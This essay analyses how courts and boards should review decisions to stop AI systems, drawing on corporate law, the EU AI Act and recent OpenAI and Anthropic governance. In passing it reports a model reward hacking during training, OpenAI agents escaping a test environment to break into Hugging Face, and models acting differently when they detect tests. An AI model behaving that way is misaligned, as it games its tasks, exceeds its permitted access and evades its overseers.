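# Should a Decision to Shut Down an AI System Be Judged by Its Process or Its Outcome?

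## What it means to judge a shutdown decision afterwards

A shutdown decision, or "stop", is a decision to pause, restrict, withdraw or halt an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a training run or a developer's operations. The oversight body that makes it may be a government department, a regulator, or a board or committee inside a company. A stop deprives users of a working product and its maker of revenue, while a failure to stop may allow serious harm. In either case, someone else, usually a court, a legislature, an inspector or a board, may later have to judge whether the body decided well.

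A reviewer can judge a shutdown decision by its process or its outcome. In a process review, the reviewer examines how the body decided, including who took part, what information and reasons they relied on, and what conflicts of interest they had. In an outcome review, the reviewer examines what followed, or what later evidence shows about the danger. There are four main positions on how to review these decisions. The first is that the reviewer should accept any careful and disinterested decision, as courts do with company directors. The second is that the reviewer should accept the decision only if its reasons and record withstand scrutiny, as courts do with government agencies. The third is that the reviewer should judge the decision by its results. The fourth is that the body should be free to act at once, with stricter review as time passes.

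### Who can order a stop, and in what forms

The mildest form of shutdown is halting a system before its release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a four-person panel that can halt the release of a new system it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). The panel, called the Safety and Security Committee, keeps this power even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This was one of the conditions under which Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A government can sometimes get the same result by asking. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, at the US government's request.

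A released model can be restricted to certain users or withdrawn altogether. A restriction can also lead to a withdrawal. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two models made by the developer Anthropic, which withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A shutdown can also stop work inside a laboratory. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back the training of one model in February 2026 after finding that the model was "reward hacking", or scoring well by exploiting flaws in its tasks. In August OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra, a model then in development, where those activities did not meet strengthened security controls. An authority can also suspend a developer's permission to operate, as California did to Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

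Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and companies' safety policies, and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Perez counted a provision if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in the capacity for one. The sample limits what this proportion shows, since thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots and five are corporate frameworks or voluntary commitments. Only three of the seven cover systems already in operation. Under the AI Act, the business using a high-risk system and the person assigned to oversee it have the power to halt it while it is running,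 but no public authority can invoke that power.

The count also leaves out general powers such as vehicle permits and export controls, which American authorities used against Cruise and Anthropic. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create a dedicated federal power.

For general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents, Perez found a single binding provision, Article 93 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission, the EU's executive, may request where "necessary and appropriate" that a provider comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must rest on a formal evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission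 can appoint independent experts for this evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation for its most drastic measures, withdrawal and recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

A Commission "request" is binding, and a provider that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

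These powers became usable on 2 August 2026. The European Commission calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the AI Office's first formal step, a round of requests for information on 24 August. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman reminded reporters that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

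### Procedure, decision and outcome

A reviewer can judge the procedure used to reach a shutdown decision, the decision itself given the evidence at the time, or what happened afterwards. A decision can do well on one of these and badly on another. A committee may hear dissent, consult outsiders, keep full minutes and still misread a plain test result, while an official may order a shutdown by telephone, without giving reasons, on evidence that would have convinced anyone. Disaster may or may not follow in either case.

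The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the difference between a decision and its outcome. The US Federal Aviation Administration barred the aircraft from flying on 13 March 2019, a day or two after the Chinese and European regulators. It acted within days of a second fatal crash, on preliminary evidence and, as Perez stresses, before any finding of cause. The cause proved to be a design flaw involving the aircraft's flight-control software, so the outcome supported the decision. If investigators had instead traced the two crashes to unrelated maintenance errors, the outcome would have been different, but the FAA would have made the same decision on the same evidence.

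"The evidence at the time" can mean only what the decider knew, or it can include what a competent decider would have noticed or asked for. A reviewer has to choose between these readings. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms in the control room indicated high pressure. The operators attributed it to a long-standing problem with condensate, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers. Carrying on made sense given what the operators believed, but it is much harder to defend given what the instruments showed. Under the wider reading, the reviewer must also judge some of the procedure, because a body that never requested the test results cannot defend its decision by saying it had not seen them.

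How much evidence is enough also depends on the legal power used. In South Korea, the head of a central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, so a reviewer has to assess a forecast. The main stop provision of Vietnam's law is triggered by a serious incident, so a reviewer can usually start from something that has already gone wrong.

### The four cases

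Leave the evidence aside for a moment and consider only what the body did and what was coming. There are four possibilities.

| | Serious harm was coming | No serious harm was coming |
|---|---|---|
| **The body orders a stop** | The stop averts the harm | Users and the developer bear the cost of a stop that averted nothing |
| **The body lets the system run** | The harm occurs | The system carries on and nobody is hurt |

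A stop in the top left cell is a *needed* stop, meaning that serious harm would have occurred without it. A stop is *warranted* if the evidence available when the body ordered it justified the order. A stop can therefore be warranted without being needed. A *missed* stop is a failure to order a warranted stop. It can fall in either cell of the bottom row, because serious harm does not always follow when a body ignores a grave warning.

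Many incidents fall in the bottom left cell. Perez had two language models from rival companies classify reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. These were not all missed chances to stop a system, because in some nobody had the technical means or the legal authority to intervene, and in others the harm may have been the first sign of trouble.

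Shutdowns can all be warranted even if most of them turn out not to have been needed. Suppose an oversight body stops 100 systems, each of which has a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm if it keeps running. Each stop causes a loss of 1 unit, and each serious harm would cause a loss of 50. Stopping all 100 systems therefore causes a loss of 100 units but prevents an expected ten harms, which would have caused a loss of 500. Every stop was warranted, although about ninety were not needed.

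The general rule behind the example is that a stop is worth ordering when the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of stopping:

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

With the numbers above, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 per cent. A body that shut systems down at risks just above this would be right to do so, even though about 49 in 50 of its shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary. The worse the possible harm is relative to the loss from stopping, the lower the threshold and the more often a sound decision will look like a false alarm.

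Short records are especially misleading. If a body correctly judges that ten systems each carry an independent 10 per cent risk of causing harm, and stops all ten, there is still about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of the stops averted anything. A negligent body that let all ten run would have the same chance of a record free of harm, even though it should have stopped every one.

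The example is simpler than real cases. It takes the 10 per cent as given, but a reviewer will often want to know where that number came from. It also assumes that stopping works and does no harm. An AI agent that loses access to one tool may continue its task with another, and shutting down a model that a hospital or power grid relies on could hurt people.

### What one ought to do, on the facts and on the evidence

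Philosophers have long debated the same gap, between what someone ought to do given the facts and what they ought to do given the evidence. The essay *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) assigns each sense of "ought" a different role. The fact-relative (or "objective") ought picks out the best decision, the one an ideal observer would advise. The evidence-relative (or "subjective") ought picks out the wisest decision given the agent's evidence, and departing from it indicates some failure in the agent.

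The standard example comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson's 1991 work. Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* also traces the idea to Donald Regan's work of 1980. A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a skin condition. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Judged by the facts, she ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, but judged by her evidence, she ought to prescribe A.

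Jill knows for certain that A is only the second-best drug, so she isn't choosing it as her best guess at the fact-relative answer. She chooses it because the alternatives carry an intolerable risk. An oversight body can be in the same position. If it cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, a temporary restriction on access may be the wisest order even if it is certain to prove either too little or too much.

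Some philosophers reject this reading and maintain that the right drug is the cure, whatever Jill could have known. Andrić's *The Case of the Miners* defends the evidence-relative side using a similar case. A reviewer doesn't need to settle this dispute, as long as they separate whether a stop was warranted by the evidence at the time from whether it was in fact needed. OpenAI said it paused some of its work with Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had a critical level of hacking ability. Later tests might show that Astra never had that ability. That would mean the pause wasn't needed, but it wouldn't settle whether the pause was warranted.

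### What a later review is for

After judging a shutdown order, a reviewer may respond in three different ways: overturn the order, blame or punish the person who gave it, or compensate those who suffered losses because of it.

A court can cancel an order to stop, but the power to issue a new one remains. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. In *Hornbeck*, a federal district court blocked the moratorium, faulting the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court held that the district court's injunction had applied only to the first.

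Railways, where anyone can pull the alarm, have long punished its misuse. A British alarm handle of 1933 carried the warning "PENALTY £5 for improper use", and it is still an offence to activate the alarm "without reasonable cause". That test depends on the evidence the passenger had at the time, so someone who smells smoke and pulls the handle has reasonable cause even if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Some people do misuse the alarm, and Perez cites one operator that recorded 219 deliberate activations in a single year.

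Compensation is for losses, which can last longer than the shutdown that caused them. After the drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits for deepwater drilling fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Cancelling the moratorium did not restore what the companies had lost.

The right standard may depend on what the judgment is used for. Whether an order should remain in force depends partly on what is known now, so new evidence ought to count. Blame concerns a person's conduct, so it is hard to justify with facts that nobody could have discovered at the time. Compensation need not involve fault, because it deals with who should bear a loss that has already occurred. Suppose a regulator withdraws a model because of a 10 per cent risk of serious harm, and three weeks of testing then show that the model is safe. The order should end, and the official who signed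 it deserves no reprimand. But neither conclusion determines who should pay for the three weeks of revenue the developer lost.

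## First position: defer to a careful and disinterested decision, as corporate law does

Courts rarely hold company directors liable for decisions that lose money. American courts apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted with care, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Unless a challenger rebuts the presumption, the court doesn't consider whether the decision was a good one. If reviewers treated shutdown decisions the same way, they would uphold a decision to stop a system or let it run as long as an informed and disinterested body had made it honestly, even if that body turned out to have misjudged the danger.

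### How the rule works

An early form of the rule appears in *Charitable Corporation v Sutton*, an English case of 1742. The corporation lent money to the poor against pledged goods, and insiders drained its funds by borrowing against worthless or nonexistent pledges. Lord Hardwicke, the judge, held that committee members who should have supervised the business could be liable, and that persistent absence from meetings was no defence. But he also said that when members had acted within their powers and the result was bad, a judge could not fairly declare that they must have foreseen it.

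Delaware law matters here because OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations. The Delaware Supreme Court gave the standard modern statement of this rule in *Aronson v Lewis* (1984), where a shareholder challenged a generous contract between a parking company and Leo Fink, who was 75 and owned 47 per cent of its shares. The court presumed that the directors had informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the contract served the company. The shareholder objected that Fink had picked every director, but the court answered that this alone did not show that they had followed his wishes instead of their own judgment.

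A challenger can rebut the presumption by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. A conflict exists, for example, if most of the directors stood to gain personally. Bad faith includes deliberately breaking the law, knowingly ignoring a duty or acting for some purpose other than the company's good. Ordinary carelessness or a poor result is not enough to rebut the presumption.

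If the plaintiff rebuts the presumption, the burden of proof moves to the directors. To win, they must then prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company, both in how they arrived at it and in its price. The court looks closely at the merits only at this stage. Suppose most of an AI company's directors own shares in a competitor and vote to withdraw their own company's best model. The court would not presume that they acted out of concern for safety, and they would have to prove that the withdrawal was right for the company.

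A challenger who can't rebut the presumption can still attack the merits of the decision on one narrow ground. A court will intervene if the decision had no rational purpose or was waste, meaning an exchange so one-sided that no person of sound judgment could think the company had received adequate value. Challengers seldom succeed on this ground. A court might intervene if a company permanently deleted its only profitable model because of a rumour, but it would not intervene if the company suspended the model for a month while engineers checked the rumour.

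*Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known example of gross negligence. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had arranged to sell the company for $55 a share. The board approved the sale in about two hours, after a 20-minute talk by Van Gorkom. The directors had no valuation of the company, had not read the merger agreement and did not ask where the $55 had come from. The price was nearly 50 per cent above the market price, so the shareholders arguably did well. The Delaware Supreme Court still held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent, and the case settled for $23.5 million.

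An AI company's board would risk the same finding, even if the danger were real, by withdrawing a product after a short briefing without reading the test results or asking how the safety team had reached its conclusion. However, the court in *Van Gorkom* stressed that no emergency had forced the directors to hurry, so a board with only hours to contain a dangerous system might be excused for a quicker decision.

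The decision alarmed directors and their insurers, and critics complained that boards mainly learned from it to build a paper trail. In 1986 Delaware's legislature allowed companies to write into their charters that directors would not owe damages for lack of care, and most large companies did. Their directors remain liable for disloyalty and bad faith, but they now rarely pay damages for honest carelessness.

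Courts scrutinise the reasons for a decision even less than the preparation. In *Shlensky v Wrigley* (1968), a minority shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the company refused to install lights at its stadium. Every other major-league team played night games, and the Cubs were losing money. The shareholder said that Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80 per cent of the company, believed that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The Illinois appeals court dismissed the case because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The court itself suggested a business reason for the refusal, that the state of the neighbourhood might affect attendance and the value of the stadium, but it didn't require the directors to prove that they had acted for that reason.

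Under the same approach, a board could keep a model off the market because it feared the effect on the public, and a court would not weigh that fear against the lost sales. The court also would not weigh the reasons of a board that released the model.

### Why courts defer

Courts and scholars usually give four justifications for the rule. The oldest is Hardwicke's point about hindsight. A judge who knows that a company failed will find it hard to imagine how the decision looked when failure was one of several possibilities.

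Judges also know less about business than directors do. A court hears evidence about a single transaction, months or years later, from witnesses the two sides picked. The judge has no experience of running a parking company or a baseball team. Directors may have relied on impressions of a market or a negotiating partner that they cannot easily reconstruct in court.

Next, directors who feared liability would avoid risks that their shareholders want them to take. Suppose a director owns 1 per cent of a company that is considering a project with a 30 per cent chance of gaining $100 million and a 70 per cent chance of losing $20 million. The company should go ahead, because its expected gain is $16 million:

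0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16

If a court would make the director repay the whole loss whenever the project failed, the director's own expected result would be a loss of $13.7 million:

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 20 = −13.7

A director who gets 1 per cent of a project's gains but must pay for all of its losses will sensibly vote against it, even if it is good for everyone else. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, relied on this kind of reasoning in *Gagliardi v TriFoods* (1996).

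The remaining justification is that shareholders voluntarily accept the risk of bad business judgment, as Judge Ralph Winter argued in *Joy v North* (1982), a federal appeals case. They choose to invest, they can spread their money over many companies so that one bad decision costs them little, and they can sell their shares or vote the directors out. An investor with equal holdings in fifty companies loses 2 per cent of the portfolio if one of them collapses, and so should prefer boards that are willing to take risks over boards that are afraid to.

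### Do the reasons hold for a public body?

Suppose a government department withdraws a developer's model, the developer sues, and the department asks the court to treat it like a board of directors.

The hindsight argument applies fully to AI shutdowns. A court that knows the model has since passed every test will be tempted to think that the danger was never credible, and experiments have found that knowing an outcome distorts people's judgment in this way. Shutdowns may be harder to judge fairly than mergers, because no one can observe a disaster that a shutdown averted, whereas a successful merger produces visible profits.

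Courts defer to directors because directors know the business better than judges do. That reason applies to a department's decision to shut down a model only if the department has relevant expertise. Few judges can tell whether test results show that a model could break into a power company's network, but a department may know much less about the model than the developer it is overruling. A regulator with its own testing staff and access to the model has a better claim to deference than a minister acting on a press report.

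The argument about risk needs more adjustment, because in a company the worry is that directors will be too cautious, and shutting down an AI system is usually the cautious choice. Taken literally, the argument would protect officials who let systems run. But the reasoning behind it is that people decide badly when they personally bear a large share of one kind of loss and get little of the benefit. An official who had to compensate developers for every shutdown that turned out to be unnecessary would be in much the same position as the director with 1 per cent of the shares.

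That is a reason to protect the official from personal liability, but a much weaker reason to leave the order in force. When a court cancels a stop, the official may be embarrassed but doesn't pay the developer's losses. The business judgment rule developed mainly in suits that sought money from directors, which is a different purpose from deciding whether a model should stay off the market.

The arguments about shareholders apply least well to a shutdown. A developer did not appoint the department that stopped its model, and it can't dismiss the officials or sell its interest in their future decisions. It might leave the country, but the order may still apply to its product, and a foreign developer has no vote. The developer's investors can diversify, and some may hold shares in competitors that gain from the stop, but its employees and a hospital that built its work around the model generally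 can't spread their risk in this way. Diversification also can't protect people from the kind of harm a shutdown is meant to prevent, if that harm is a catastrophe that affects the whole economy.

Public bodies answer to the public at large through elected governments, and supporters of deference can reply that this makes them accountable too. But a majority may be glad to see one unpopular company bear the whole cost of a precaution that benefits everyone else. When a board wastes a company's money, the loss falls on all the shareholders, roughly in proportion to their shares.

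Directors also owe a duty of loyalty to the company whose assets they are risking, whereas a department owes no such duty to the developer. The usual conflict-of-interest test is whether the decision-maker has a personal financial stake, which officials seldom have, so it would not detect a minister who wanted to punish a critic or favour a rival firm. The developer could try to prove bad faith, but would have to overcome a presumption of honesty with evidence that is mostly in the government's files.

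A court therefore has good reason to distrust its own opinion about how dangerous a model was, but less reason to presume that a public body was careful and honest. That presumption rests largely on a relationship between directors and shareholders that doesn't exist here. The court could leave the technical judgment to the department and still require it to show how it reached that judgment.

### Stops ordered inside companies

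When a company's own board orders a stop, the business judgment rule applies as law. The shareholders who lose revenue bought their shares knowing that directors would make such decisions. If the board lets a dangerous system run, many of the people who could be hurt are outsiders who never chose the directors. The argument from consent therefore supports deference more strongly when a board stops a system than when it refuses to. But the rule protects an informed, honest decision to release a model as much as one to halt it. Injured outsiders may have claims under other laws, but they cannot sue the directors for running the company badly.

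Directors of an ordinary company need to be careful about how they justify shutting down a model. In *eBay v Newmark* (2010), the two controlling shareholders of craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had adopted a measure against eBay, a minority shareholder, and argued that it protected the site's public-service culture. The Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the measure, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation could not openly pursue such a goal at the stockholders' expense. A board that shuts down a model is therefore safest saying that a disaster would ruin the business, because saying that it is sacrificing profit for the good of humanity invites a lawsuit.

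The public benefit corporation, which Delaware introduced in 2013, removes this difficulty. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk. Musk's offer was so far above the company's value that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The public benefit form is meant to free directors from having to accept such an offer.

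Delaware's courts first ruled on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v Tilden Park*. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, describes a company that turned to two existing investors for capital. The deal would raise their stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent, and other stockholders sued the committee that had negotiated it. The court dismissed the claims under a statutory provision that protects a balancing decision if it was informed and disinterested and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The judge read the last condition as a test for waste.

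This is close to the business judgment rule, but it allows a wider range of reasons. The stockholders lost because they complained mainly that the committee had not tested the market for a better price, and the court found that this did not challenge the balancing as a whole. A stockholder who complained only about the revenue lost by shutting down an AI system would have the same problem.

The balancing duty is less useful to anyone who wants a company to stop. Under the Delaware statute, only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The directors owe no duty to the people whose interests they are supposed to weigh. A person put at risk by a released model therefore cannot ask a court to find that the directors balanced those interests badly.

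### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's commitments of October 2025 replace balancing with a stricter duty for safety decisions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the commercial company's board must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas, benefits all of humanity. The same duty covers the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

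A stockholder who sued over a halted release would have little to argue. The decision-makers were not allowed to consider lost revenue, which would be the obvious complaint. The stockholder would have to show that they had a personal conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent, or that nobody could rationally have thought the halt served the mission.

If the committee wrongly failed to halt a release, an attorney general would be the more likely challenger. The Delaware Department of Justice represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter alongside its California counterpart and would "file a lawsuit" if necessary. A public official can act for outsiders who had no say in choosing the directors,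 which partly makes up for their lack of consent.

The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows the restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said that the committee had formally requested two model delays, that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. The group notes that the dates and reasons remain unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether those delays were warranted or whether the committee should have requested more.

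Deference also depends on the committee being disinterested and informed. The chair is barred from the commercial company's board but attends its meetings and receives its papers. Most of the nonprofit's directors sit on both boards. This overlap creates no formal conflict on safety, because the undertakings give both boards the same duty. The practical worry is that the prospect of profits could sway the directors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two directors who recently joined both boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. In September 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board but became only a non-voting observer on the commercial one.

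The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff to oversee the company. Without such staff, it must rely heavily on what the company's employees choose to tell it. For a similar reason, Montagnani and Passador (2026) question judicial deference wherever directors rely on opaque AI systems that they cannot meaningfully challenge. If a committee can't examine the model and has only the developer's summary of the tests, a court has less reason to assume that the committee's judgment is better than its own.

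### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was now due to start in January, according to the passage of the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if needed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies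 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. One of its new shareholders could sue, arguing that the company gave up part of its lead for no reason, since by its own account nothing had gone wrong.

The case would almost certainly fail. The founders have a large financial stake in the company's success, so the delay hurt them too, and a sincere belief in slowing down is not the kind of personal interest that rebuts the presumption. The shareholder could ask what information the decision-makers had, but postponing training in order to secure it plainly has a rational purpose. The absence of an incident would not change that, because the business judgment rule doesn't require directors to wait for damage before they take precautions.

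The court would also need to know who made the decision. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that under Anthropic's safety policy the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether risk assessments are adequate and on the development plans that follow. Delaware officers owe the same duties as directors, but Delaware courts have said less about how far the business judgment rule protects officers. The policy is stricter when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The board and an independent trust must then both approve the decision.

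That body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, complicates the idea that shareholders can replace directors they dislike. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, says that the trust elects a majority of the board and that its members are to have no financial stake in the company. Stokel-Walker puts that majority at four of seven directors. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on the others. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes, and Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that the company warned investors that its directors and managers would be difficult to replace. Shareholders can't easily enforce the trust's terms either. Sharma reports that, to sue, outside shareholders would need 10 per cent of a defined class of votes, held for at least a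 year and throughout the lawsuit.

Investors still consent only in the sense that they knew the terms and can sell. They had fair warning about stops in particular, because the founders' letter in the same filing described how Anthropic had given up substantial revenue by holding back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards (Gadinis, 2026). Someone who bought shares after reading that is in a poor position to object to a six-week delay.

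A permanent halt would be harder to defend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Its directors must still balance stockholders' interests against other interests, so they would need to show that they had considered the financial loss and judged it justified. OpenAI's directors would have to disregard the loss when weighing the same evidence.

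The trust also matters to anyone who fears that Anthropic will stop too rarely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Legal protection for a decision to stop does little good if the people who want to stop can lose their authority. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reversed itself within days under pressure from employees and investors. A later review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal, but the episode still shows that a board's decision can collapse without a court second-guessing it.

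### When directors never looked

The court in *Aronson* said that the business judgment rule can protect a board's conscious decision not to act, but not a failure to act when the board made no decision. This is the rule's most important limit in cases where an AI system should have been shut down but wasn't. A committee that reads alarming test results, discusses them and lets the model run will usually be safe from liability, but a committee that never sees the results may not be.

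Chancellor Allen set out the duty to monitor in *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors for referring patients, and its shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented them. In reviewing a proposed settlement, Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing such problems to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v Ritter* (2006) that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. Either failure counts as bad faith, so a charter that excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness does not protect them.

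Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and for two decades courts dismissed nearly all of them. One that survived was *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. A listeria outbreak in 2015 had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the shareholders alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report it. Blue Bell had inspectors and written procedures at its plants, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that these were not a substitute for a system at board level, and allowed the case to proceed. It reasoned that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream.

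The Boeing case arose from the two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue the directors because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no channel for employees' safety complaints. After the first crash, the board accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. The court treated that crash as a warning the directors ignored. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

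These rulings did not require either board to have made the right decision about the product. If Boeing's directors had received proper safety reports after the first crash, debated grounding the fleet and decided against it, they might have had a strong defence, even though more than 150 people would still have died in the second crash.

The same reasoning probably applies to AI developers, since model safety is at least as central to their business as food safety is to an ice cream maker's. But *Caremark* claims usually concern breaches of law, and in a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery refused to extend them to ordinary business risk. A dangerous model may break no law. However, Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53, an AI safety statute, if it fails to follow its own published Frontier Governance Framework.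 Such laws turn a company's safety promises into legal duties that its board must monitor.

The attack on Hugging Face, an AI platform, shows the kind of facts a court would have to establish. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI was not running its tools for monitoring the models' reasoning on these tests.

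A bad decision by employees does not make directors liable. Under *Caremark*, the directors' liability would depend on whether OpenAI had a working way to get such warnings to the Safety and Security Committee, and on what the committee did with any it received. The group found no public information on either point. The committee's existence would help the directors, since Blue Bell and Boeing had nothing comparable, but it would protect them much less if nobody kept it informed.

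Gadinis also sees monitoring as Anthropic's weak point. The company warns in its filing that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of them, and that it may no longer fully understand its own processes as its AI writes most of its code. Directors who have published such a warning can hardly claim that the problem surprised them.

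### A "social business judgment standard"

In May 2026 a jury found that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Gadinis responded in Fortune by proposing that courts review AI companies' safety decisions under a "social business judgment standard". Gadinis argued that courts already check whether a board took its job seriously when it sold the company or dismissed the chief executive, and that they could do the same for AI safety.

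Under the proposal, a company would set its safety policies through a structured, transparent process, with documented expert advice, named decision-makers and stated reasons. It would make particular people responsible for carrying them out, and senior officers would be accountable when a model crossed a capability threshold. It would also audit its own compliance and report the results to a board committee with the independence and expertise to act. Courts would not decide how safe a model has to be.

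Gadinis's standard would require considerably more than the existing rule does. An AI company would have to give a reason for its decision, which the Cubs' directors never had to do. Decisions and monitoring would also be judged together, while Delaware covers them with two separate bodies of law. A board could no longer defend a release merely by showing that it had held an informed discussion if the company had no policy for such releases or had never checked whether staff followed its policy.

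The standard would also count against stops that a company improvises. Gadinis objects to "unbridled discretion exercised case by case". In September 2026 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the companies' temporary slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's delay may have been wise, but a policy that specified in advance what level of security each new model requires would let outsiders check whether the company had complied, and would make it harder for the company to skip the next delay unnoticed.

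Sharma suggests more specific rules for boards. A company should state who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot go ahead first and explain later. Sharma would also have the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, because a company that can't afford a pause has in effect already decided against one.

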